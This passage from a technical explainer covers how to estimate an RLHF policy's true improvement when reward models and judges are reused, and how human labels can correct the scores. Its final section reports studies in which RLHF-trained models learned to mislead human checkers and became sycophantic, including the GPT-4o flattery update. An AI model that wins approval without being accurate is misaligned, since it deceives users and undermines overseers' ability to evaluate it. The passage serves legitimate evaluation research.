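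The paper then retrained the policy with the original wording of the criteria, but gave credit for a group of criteria only if the response met all of them. The score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Adding up the criteria was therefore part of the problem, because a policy could make up for missing the most important point by mentioning many minor ones. In science, regrouping helped much less, so the content of the criteria matters too.

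It also had judges from two model families compare the starting model with the trained policy, without giving them a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the starting model, excluding ties.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

The judges agree that training made the medical policy worse and the writing policy better. They disagree on whether it helped in science, and a developer who used only one judge would have had no reason to doubt its result. It therefore seems wise to report each judge's results separately and to get human judgments where they conflict.

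## What happens when the held-out score is used again and again?

A held-out evaluator, whether a second reward model or a judge from another company, is no longer held out once somebody acts on its scores. Suppose a developer stops training when the held-out score peaks, keeps the best of several checkpoints, tries other values of the KL penalty and then picks the best of several training methods. Although no policy trains on the held-out score, each decision favors policies that the held-out model happens to overrate, so its split-specific error $\langle e_2 \rangle$ no longer averages zero for the policy finally chosen. Ordinary test sets become unreliable in the same way. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists tuning settings, choosing variables and deciding when to stop as common ways of reusing them.

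### Reusing prompts and reusing a reward model

With an ordinary test set, luck in the score comes mainly from which items were sampled. A held-out reward model adds its own errors, which using more prompts doesn't reduce. In the earlier length example, the gain varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the reward model's error on a whole policy had a standard deviation of 0.2.

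Suppose a developer trains ten equally good policies with different settings and keeps the one with the highest held-out score. If the errors are independent across policies, the winner's score is too high by these amounts on average:

| Prompts per policy | Overstatement from prompts | Overstatement from the held-out model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 2,250 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
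| 22,500 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Using a hundred times as many prompts removes only a tenth of the overstatement. Scoring the winner on fresh prompts would remove the overstatement in the prompt column but not the overstatement in the model column. To remove both, the developer also needs a reward model trained on other data. The intervals for a single choice among checkpoints also leave out error from the reward model if their standard errors count only variation between prompts.

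Real policies often give similar responses, so the held-out model's errors are correlated across policies and the overstatement would be smaller than in the table.

### Why feedback makes it worse

When the candidates are fixed in advance, the overstatement grows slowly with their number $k$, roughly as $\sqrt{\log k}$. It can grow much faster when each new candidate depends on earlier scores.

Blum and Hardt (2015) show this in *The Ladder* with an attack on machine learning competitions, where participants predict hidden labels and a public leaderboard reports their accuracy. The attacker submits random sets of labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and then submits their majority vote for each label. By our calculation, with 4,000 yes-or-no labels and 1,000 random submissions, the best single submission scores about 52.6% and the majority vote about 61%, although both would get 50%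 on new labels.

Dwork and colleagues got a similar result without an attacker. They simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 variables unrelated to the label. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in training. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. Checking each variable on the held-out set, as a precaution, selected chance correlations that appeared in both sets, and the classifier combined them.

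### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm named Thresholdout, and the analyst can use the held-out data only through it. The analyst can ask for the average of any function with values between 0 and 1, such as whether a classifier gets an item right.

1. Thresholdout computes the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 plus a little random noise, it returns the training average.
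3. Otherwise it returns the held-out average with noise added, and takes one unit from a budget $B$.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that reveal very little about any single record. An analyst who learns almost nothing about individual records can't fit a model to their peculiarities. For $m$ questions, all the answers are within $\tau$ of the truth with probability $1-\beta$ if the number of held-out items is of the order of

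$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2} \cdot \min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B \ln\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\right\},$$

as long as fewer than $B$ questions concern functions whose training average is clearly wrong. The first factor is roughly what $m$ questions fixed in advance would need, so the price of adaptive questions depends on how often the analyst overfits.

The constants in the theorem are far too large for practical use. With 100 questions, a budget of ten, an accuracy of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, we calculate that the theorem requires about 14 million held-out items. Dwork and colleagues used much less noise in their simulation than the proof requires, and that smaller amount still prevented the overfitting.

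The Ladder solves a narrower problem. It reports a new score only if that score beats the participant's previous best by a margin $\eta$, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the reported best can improve only about $1/\eta$ times. This limits how many different sequences of feedback a participant could receive. The proof then applies an ordinary error bound to every submission that could follow from any of those sequences.

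For $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, while an ordinary leaderboard's error can reach the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$ under the majority-vote attack. No method can guarantee an error below about $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 items, and ignoring constants, these formulas give 0.16 for the Ladder, 0.50 for the ordinary leaderboard and 0.04 for the lower limit.

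Blum and Hardt also tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, using 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The rankings barely changed. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the test shows that the Ladder does no harm to honest participants but not that they need it. The protection weakens when one participant has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A similar problem would arise if several teams in one company shared their results but tracked their own best scores.

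### Do these guarantees cover a learned evaluator?

Both guarantees concern the average of a fixed function over the population the items come from. If the items are prompts and the function is the held-out model's score, Thresholdout protects the estimate of that model's average score over all prompts. This average still contains $\langle b \rangle$ and $\langle e_2 \rangle$, so a developer could follow the procedure exactly, avoid overfitting to the prompts, and still overfit to the held-out model.

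We could instead treat the preference comparisons used to train the held-out model as the items. The theory extends to any statistic that changes little when one record changes. If replacing one comparison could change a policy's held-out gain by at most a small known amount, differential privacy would limit $\langle e_2 \rangle$ too. But developers have no such bound on that change for a fine-tuned neural network.

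Thresholdout would also use up its budget quickly, because the budget shrinks each time the training and held-out averages clearly differ, and for optimized policies they usually do. In the running example with half the error shared, the gap is 0.63 out of a train gain of 2.50. The theorem also holds for any other guess in place of the training average, so the developer could use the train gain reduced by a fraction learned from other pairs of reward models.

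Another of Dwork and colleagues' results carries over better. Suppose everything a developer has learned from the held-out data can be written in $k$ bits. If an error has probability at most $\beta$ for any policy fixed in advance, its probability for the policy finally chosen is at most $2^k \beta$. The bound comes from adding the probabilities over all $2^k$ possible $k$-bit messages, so it holds for any evaluator, including a neural network trained on the held-out data.

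For example, suppose $\langle e_2 \rangle$ is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2. The held-out model then overrates a policy fixed in advance by more than 0.8 with a probability of about 0.00003. Picking one of 1,024 finished checkpoints uses ten bits, and so do ten yes-or-no answers about whether the held-out score has improved. In either case, the probability that the chosen policy is overrated by more than 0.8 is at most about 3%. With 20 bits, the margin has to rise from 0.8 to about 1.1 to keep the same 3% limit. A developer who reads a detailed curve of held-out scores after every run may use far more bits, so it seems wise to look rarely and record only clear improvements, as the Ladder does.

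The calculation assumes the normal distribution is accurate far into its tail. It also limits only split-specific error, so any shared error is additional.

### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Hu and Tang measured how much reuse inflates scores in their self-improvement loops. In each round, the language model receives four of its mistakes and writes four new versions of its instructions. The loop keeps the best version if it beats the current instructions on a small selection set, which stays the same in every round. They measured real accuracy on another 600 questions that the loop never uses.

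Their model of one round writes the measured gain of rewrite $k$ over the current instructions as

$$\hat\Delta_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k.$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the true gain, $\eta_k$ is an error particular to that rewrite, and $c$ is an error that all the rewrites in the round have in common because they face the same questions and the same current instructions. (This isn't the shared error $b$ of two reward models, since a fresh set of questions would change it.) If the true gains have standard deviation $s$ and the particular errors have standard deviation $e_\eta$, the best of $K$ rewrites is overstated by

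$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e_\eta^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e_\eta^2}} + E[c].$$

The first term is the best-of-n formula again. The common error $c$ averages zero on fresh questions and doesn't affect which rewrite wins, but it does affect whether the winner appears to beat the current instructions. Accepting only positive gains therefore selects for lucky values of $c$, even with a single candidate. If a rewrite is truly worse than the current instructions by one standard error and the loop accepts it anyway, its measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average.

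This matters because most rewrites were harmful. After the first round, only 4 to 39% improved on the current instructions, depending on the setting. In the first round, before the selection set had been reused, the model's predictions for 16 questions were accurate on average. It predicted that accepted rewrites would be overstated by 9.0 points, and they were overstated by 9.1. Predictions for individual settings were off by several points.

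Later acceptances were overstated by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 points given by the formula for fresh questions. Hu and Tang suggest that this is because the current instructions won partly by luck on the same questions, so each challenger has to beat a score that is too high. They call this lock-in. It makes the loop less likely to accept a challenger, but the current score still becomes more inflated over the rounds. With 16 questions, the inflation averaged 13.6 points after the tenth round.

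Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses before running their main study, in which they repeated each setting eight times. The table shows how far the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy, and how much accuracy really improved. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 types, and in Banking77 it sorts bank customers' messages into 77.

| Model and task | Excess, 16 questions | Excess, 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
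|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The best-supported hypothesis was that a larger selection set would reduce the excess. The reduction was statistically significant in three settings and just missed significance on Banking77. Larger sets were also expected to produce larger real gains, which they did on TREC but not clearly on GSM8K. The other hypotheses failed. Loops with 16 questions had seemed to make the model worse on Banking77 in earlier runs, but they didn't do so reliably in this test. A Bayesian acceptance rule, calibrated on a pilot study, ended 2.1 points below the rule of keeping whatever scored better. Choosing on half of the questions and confirming on the other half ended 1.6 points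 below that same rule, though neither overall difference was statistically significant.

Shrinkage worked well within a round. With 16 questions, the winners' measured advantage over the other rewrites was 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinking it by a reliability estimated from the loop's own records brought it within 0.6 points of the held-out figure. Shrinkage worked less well for a loop's reported total gain. The average bias fell from 10.8 points to 0.7, but the typical error of a single report was still 10.7 points, because the rounds had also accumulated common error, which shrinkage can't remove.

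Hu and Tang did better with a small audit, which scored the original and final instructions on 64 questions the loop had never used. This removed the bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, using a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. With a held-out reward model, a similar audit would need a new reward model as well as new prompts.

The problem also occurs with GEPA and MIPROv2, two published tools that search for better prompts. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's validation score on TREC rose by 45.0 points when the real gain was 18.5, an overstatement of 26.5. MIPROv2's validation score on Banking77 rose by 5.0 points for prompts that were actually 1.6 points worse, an overstatement of 6.6. With 256 questions, GEPA understated its gain by 1.9 points and MIPROv2 overstated its gain by 2.4. GEPA's developers report results on separate test sets, so their published gains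 don't have this problem.

### Reporting a score after the search

A developer can also leave the search unchanged and evaluate its results afterward. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called SIREN. It freezes a shortlist of prompts or programs from the search, then randomly splits a separate pool of test items in half. It uses one half to weight the candidates and the other to calculate their weighted average score, and it averages the results over ten such splits. The confidence interval accounts for each item's effect on both the weights and the scores.

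SIREN estimates how well a prompt does on average when it is picked at random from this shortlist, with probabilities given by the weights. In the main experiments the weights are proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is the prompt's accuracy, between 0 and 1. A prompt with an accuracy of 0.35 therefore gets only about 5% more weight than one with 0.30, so this estimate is close to the plain average of the shortlist. A developer who intends to deploy the best prompt needs an estimate of that prompt's accuracy instead.

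On mathematics and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the highest observed score exceeded SIREN's target by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, while SIREN's average error was never more than 0.2 points. But part of the excess is a real difference between the best prompt and an average one. When Zhang and colleagues picked the top prompt on one half of the pool and tested it on the other, it scored only 0.7 to 0.9 points below the highest observed score. That gap is probably closer to the size of the selection bias.

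In a simulation with near-ties, the smooth weights did keep coverage of the 95% intervals between 93.7% and 96.0%, while coverage fell to 89.8% when the method always picked the top candidate. All the guarantees are conditional on the finished search, so they don't cover how a new search would turn out.

SIREN splits only the test items, so the closest equivalent for a held-out reward model is to divide the held-out comparisons in two and train an evaluator on each part, one for making decisions and the other for a single final report.

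### Why have popular test sets held up so well?

If reuse always did this much damage, image classifiers tuned on the same public test sets for about ten years should have improved much less on new images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following each benchmark's original instructions as closely as they could. Accuracy was lower on the new images than on the original ones, by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet.

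Such a drop can come from overfitting to the old images, a difference between the old and new images, or chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could explain only about one point of the drop. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared many classifiers. If later classifiers had improved by overfitting, their gains should have been smaller on the new images. Instead, each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, and the ranking hardly changed.

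They attribute most of the drop to harder images. Three ways of choosing correctly labeled ImageNet images from the same candidates gave average accuracies up to 14 points apart. They couldn't rule out that reuse had lowered every classifier's accuracy by the same number of points, since that wouldn't change the pattern.

Kaggle competitions avoid this difficulty because the organizers hold back test data from the same source. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) and *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) both report that a study of over a hundred competitions found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Results for tuning are more mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that choosing settings by validation score did no harm in about 60% of runs and some harm in the rest.

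Several explanations are possible. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the old record are unknowingly using the Ladder. Recht and colleagues add that standard training methods may produce only a limited range of models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proposes that similarity between models protects the test set, much as correlated errors do when a developer chooses among checkpoints.

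Some of this should apply to held-out reward models, because neighboring checkpoints resemble one another and a developer who acts only on clear improvements uses few bits of information from the score. But the benchmarks had thousands of items with fixed labels, whereas a held-out reward model has systematic flaws that a search can find. The new ImageNet images also show that a change in how data is collected can shift scores substantially while leaving the ranking almost intact. A heavily reused evaluator may therefore still rank policies well even when its estimate of their improvement has become unreliable. Reuse is probably a minor problem for a developer choosing among a few dozen similar checkpoints. For an automated search that reads the held-out score hundreds of times, the loops of Hu and Tang are a closer comparison than ImageNet.

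## How can human labels correct a held-out score?

A developer who has overused a held-out reward model can train another, but the new model will still have the error shared by models trained with the same recipe. To measure that error, people have to judge the optimized policy's own responses. In the running example, the reward models' scores alone were compatible with a true reward of 1.88, 1.25 or 0 for the best-of-16 winners. Accurate human ratings of those winners would average close to the correct figure, so a modest number of ratings would be enough to identify it.

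A developer can combine a few human ratings with many held-out scores. For now, we assume that people give numerical ratings on the reward model's scale, with the base policy's average at zero.

1. Sample $N$ responses from the optimized policy, score them with the held-out model and average the scores.
2. Sample $m$ more responses in the same way, score them and have people rate them.
3. Average the difference between rating and score over these $m$ responses, and add it to the first average.

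With $h_i$ for the human rating of response $i$, the label-corrected estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_2(x_j,y_j) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[h_i - r_2(x_i,y_i)\big].$$

Suppose 10,000 responses have an average held-out score of 1.88. Another 100 have an average held-out score of 1.94 and an average human rating of 1.32. The ratings average 0.62 lower than the scores, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 1.88 − 0.62 = 1.26. This is lower than the average rating of 1.32 because the 100 rated responses happened to score 0.06 higher on average than the 10,000.

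If the ratings are right on average, the second term removes both the shared error $\langle b \rangle$ and the error particular to this held-out model, $\langle e_2 \rangle$.

Survey statisticians have long used this formula under the name "difference estimator". Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended the idea to quantiles and regression coefficients. For an average, the two terms are independent, so the variance is

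$$\frac{\sigma^2_{h-r_2}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{r_2}}{N},$$

where $\sigma_{h-r_2}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between rating and score. Scores are cheap, so $N$ can be large and the first term dominates.

The rated responses must be a random sample from the same policy and the same kind of prompts as the scored ones, not a selection of suspicious cases. The developer must also finalize the reward model and the policy before collecting the ratings. A poor reward model only increases the variance of the corrected estimate, so even the train reward model would give an unbiased one. But if the developer corrects the scores of ten policies and keeps the best, the winner's curse will again bias that policy's score upward.

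### How many ratings does it take?

Among the best-of-16 winners in the running example, the difference between true reward and held-out score has a standard deviation of about 1, so 100 exact ratings give a standard error of about 0.1. The hidden overstatement of 0.63 is more than six times that. A typical 95% interval for the mean true reward would run from 1.05 to 1.45, well below the held-out score of 1.88. Even ten ratings would give a standard error of 0.3, small enough for the overstatement to raise suspicion.

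However, the reward model doesn't help here. The winners' true rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.80, so a developer who averaged the 100 ratings and ignored the scores would get a standard error of 0.08. *PPI++* (2023) points out that inaccurate predictions can make the original method worse than using labels alone. Its remedy is to multiply every score in the formula by a number $\lambda$. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, and with many scored responses the best choice is

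$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h, r_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(r_2)}.$$

By our calculation this is 0.39 for the best-of-16 winners.

| Method | Standard error with 100 ratings | Ratings needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings alone | 0.080 | 260 |
| Full correction ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.096 | 365 |
| Tuned correction ($\lambda = 0.39$) | 0.068 | 185 |

The held-out model reduces the number of human ratings needed by a little under 30%, or by about 11% if the ratings have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A held-out model that predicted people's ratings better would reduce the number more.

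These figures also assume we know the base policy's average exactly. If people have to rate 100 of its responses too, the standard error of the gain under the full correction rises from 0.10 to about 0.14.

### People usually compare responses

Raters more often choose between two responses than give a number, and the method still works with these choices if the developer estimates a win rate. For each prompt, raters see one response from the optimized policy and one from the base policy, in random order. The label is 1 if they prefer the optimized policy's response and 0 otherwise. The held-out model's prediction is $\sigma(r_2(y) - r_2(y_0))$, where $y_0$ is the base policy's response. The correction is the average label minus the average prediction.

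Comparisons carry much less information than exact ratings. Suppose one unit of reward in the running example is one point on the Bradley–Terry scale. People would then prefer the best-of-16 response about 72% of the time, while the held-out model would predict 77%, so an overstatement of 0.63 points appears as a difference of five percentage points. With 100 comparisons the standard error is 4.4 percentage points, and the developer probably wouldn't notice the difference. Nearly 300 comparisons are needed for it to reach two standard errors, compared with about ten exact ratings.

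Another problem is that converting the win rate back into points underestimates the average gain. A win rate of 72% corresponds to a lead of 0.96 points, but the average true gain is 1.25. Once a response is clearly better, improving it further barely raises its chance of winning, so large gains on some prompts add little more to the win rate than moderate gains would. A logistic regression whose only input is which policy wrote the response would also give 0.96. It's simpler to report the corrected win rate and compare it with the predicted one.

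Numerical ratings avoid these difficulties but can be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in the PRISM dataset received ratings across the entire scale. Its explanation is that people may have no real preference about routine content such as greetings. Collecting more ratings will average out random variation, but it won't average out the effects of presentation order unless the developer randomizes the order.

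### Were the labels and scores about the same conversations?

Bai and colleagues saw how much the choice of conversations matters when they checked their final policies against human preferences. The reward model's scores during training had predicted much larger improvements than crowdworkers' choices showed. The two figures came from different kinds of conversation, so the gap need not mean that the reward model had failed. During training, the policy added one reply to a conversation that other models had written. In the crowdworkers' tests, the two policies being compared wrote the replies from the beginning, and the worker chose one at each step.

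An appendix to their paper uses four measurements to separate the possible causes. It converts them all to Elo, a rating scale from chess on which one Bradley–Terry point is about 174 units.

| Measurement | Conversations | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Held-out prompts | Reward model's average score |
| 2 | Crowdworkers' conversations | Reward model's average score |
| 3 | Crowdworkers' conversations | Which response the reward model prefers |
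| 4 | Crowdworkers' conversations | Which response people prefer |

The first and second measurements differ only in the conversations used, and this explained a significant part of the discrepancy. The second and third measurements gave similar results, so using the size of the reward model's scores rather than only its choices made little difference. The researchers had suspected that the size might be misleading. For example, if response A leads B by two points and B leads C by two, people's preference for A over C may be weaker than a four-point lead implies.

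Only the difference between the third and fourth measurements shows how far the reward model's scores depart from human judgments of the same responses. The policies were trained with this reward model, so the difference could include selection bias as well as shared error.

The label-corrected estimate can go wrong in the same way if the correction and the average score come from different data. Suppose a reward model gives a policy an average score of 2.0 on held-out prompts and 1.4 in live conversations, where people rate it 1.1. The correction from the live conversations is −0.3, and adding it to 2.0 gives 1.7, far above the live human rating of 1.1. The developer should add it to the live average of 1.4 instead.

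### Can a developer reuse old labels?

New ratings take time, and a developer may already have many ratings of the base policy's responses. Inverse probability weighting makes these old responses stand in for the new policy's. Each one gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

so a response that the optimized policy gives three times as often as the base policy counts three times. The average of $w_i h_i$ is then an unbiased estimate of the optimized policy's average rating. Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) adds the reward model to reduce the variance:

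$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_2(x_j,y_j) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\big[h_i - r_2(x_i,y_i)\big].$$

The first sum uses responses from the optimized policy, while the second uses the old ones. If the rated responses also come from the optimized policy, every weight is 1 and the estimate is the same as the label-corrected estimate.

Bastani and colleagues say inverse probability weighting requires that we know the original probabilities and that the new policy is independent of the data used to evaluate it. So we can't use ratings that were used to train the train reward model. For augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW), we also shouldn't use ratings that were used to train the held-out model, which means setting aside a third portion of the data.

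For best-of-n, no weight exceeds $n$, because a response can win only if it is among the $n$ draws, which has probability at most $n\,\pi_0(y \mid x)$. A response whose train score has fractional rank $u$ among the base policy's responses gets the weight $nu^{n-1}$. With $n = 16$, the weight is almost zero for a median response and exceeds 1 only in the top 17%. In the running example, we calculate that 1,000 old ratings would give a standard error of about 0.11, roughly the same as 80 new ones.

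When the optimized policy is far from the base, reweighting requires far more old ratings. The KL distance is the average logarithm of the weight over the optimized policy's responses, so at a distance of 10 a typical response has a weight of about $e^{10}$, or 22,000. By the usual measure of effective sample size, matching 100 new ratings would take at least 2.2 million old ones. Taufiq, Doucet and colleagues describe the high variance of weighted estimates when two policies overlap little in *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*.

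The failure can also be hard to notice. If none of the old responses resembles what the optimized policy now writes, all the weights in the sample will be close to zero. The correction will then be close to zero, with a small standard error, and the developer will get a nearly unchanged held-out score that the human labels appear to confirm.

Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) use a similar correction in *PERRY* for decisions made in several steps, such as treating sepsis. They fit a simulator to half of the historical records and use it to estimate a new policy's value. They correct that estimate with reweighted real outcomes from the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. Their intervals were reliable in tests on inventory control, robotics and healthcare. The theory requires bounded weights, and in practice they sometimes cap the weights at the square root of the number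 of records, which adds a bias that the theory doesn't account for. With 10,000 records the cap would be 100, so a response that should have a weight of 22,000 would get less than half a percent of that weight.

The weights vary even more for old comparisons, because each comparison has two responses and its weight is the product of two ratios. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reweighted old comparisons to retrain the reward model as the policy changed. To control the variance, they raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a billion into 1.02. In one summarization experiment, the method raised the win rate from 59.6% to 68.6% with one retraining and to 71.7% with two. But they had also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from a more recent policy, and that change alone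 gave 67.5%. These were single runs, so it's hard to say how much the reweighting contributed.

### Correcting a judge with few labels

Researchers who use language models as judges have the same problem as a developer with a held-out reward model, and several recent papers test ways to correct the scores. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimated win rates for three pairs of models. When the judge's bias was substantial, uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win rate. Intervals from PPI++ and two other corrections were narrow and contained it about 90% of the time. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts PPI to search results, where people label single documents but the quality measure applies to a whole query.

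Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take another approach, borrowed from medical testing. Let $q_1$ be the share of good responses that the judge accepts and $q_0$ the share of bad ones that it rejects. If a fraction $\theta$ of the responses are good, the judge accepts a fraction

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

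If a judge accepts 90% of good responses ($q_1 = 0.9$) and rejects 70% of bad ones ($q_0 = 0.7$), and half of the responses are good, it accepts 60% overall. The formula corrects this to 50%, the true share. The developer estimates $q_1$ and $q_0$ from a small human-labeled sample. In one example, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than ten percentage points wide.

The same labels might be more useful without the judge. Under this correction, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad responses must be right more than 85% of the time to beat a plain average of the labels. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

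The formula remains correct when the share of good responses differs between the labeled sample and the test set, whereas the difference estimator becomes biased. A developer can therefore reuse labels from the base policy without weights, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and optimization can change them. Suppose the policy learns to make bad responses look good, and $q_0$ falls from 0.7 to 0.5. If half of its responses are good, the judge now accepts 70%. Using the old error rates, the developer would estimate that 67% are good.

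### When people are misled too

Human ratings also contain errors, and the raters may share the training annotators' biases. If they overrate the optimized policy's responses relative to the base policy's by $\langle a \rangle$ on average, the corrected estimate converges to $\langle r \rangle + \langle a \rangle$. If such biases cause half of the hidden overstatement in the running example, the corrected score will be about 1.56 instead of 1.25. More ratings will narrow the interval but won't remove this error.

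High agreement between raters wouldn't rule this out, since they could all be making the same mistake. In any case, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review that found that most major RLHF papers don't report agreement in their methods sections.

Optimization can also make people's errors worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to check an answer or ten minutes to check a program. Training with a general reward model raised people's approval of the story answers by 9.4 percentage points, although accuracy barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of the answers before training and 70.2% after. Approval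 of the programs rose by 14.3 points, also with little real improvement. Correcting a score with these ratings would have counted the higher approval as progress.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that this came from ordinary training. They found that the code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the story. With no way to learn to answer correctly, the policy could only learn to be persuasive. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They repeated only one of the three setups and didn't rerun the human study. The original experiment still shows that a policy can win people's approval without becoming more accurate, but it's weak evidence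 of how often that happens when the policy can learn to answer correctly.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in AI assistants. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating, but misleading statements, including unverified claims, also became more common.

Fresh human judgments of a new policy's own responses, which the label-corrected estimate needs, can still favor the wrong model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that this weakened the main reward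 signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some testers thought the updated model seemed slightly off, but users liked its responses in A/B tests, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company went ahead because of those results.

Better judgments can correct ordinary ratings, just as ratings correct scores. A developer could have experts re-rate a random subset of the responses with no time limit, then adjust the ordinary ratings by the average difference between the two sets of ratings. For the story questions, Wen and colleagues took the correct answers from groups of three to five people who had read without a time limit. This kind of correction works only where somebody can recognize a good response given enough time.
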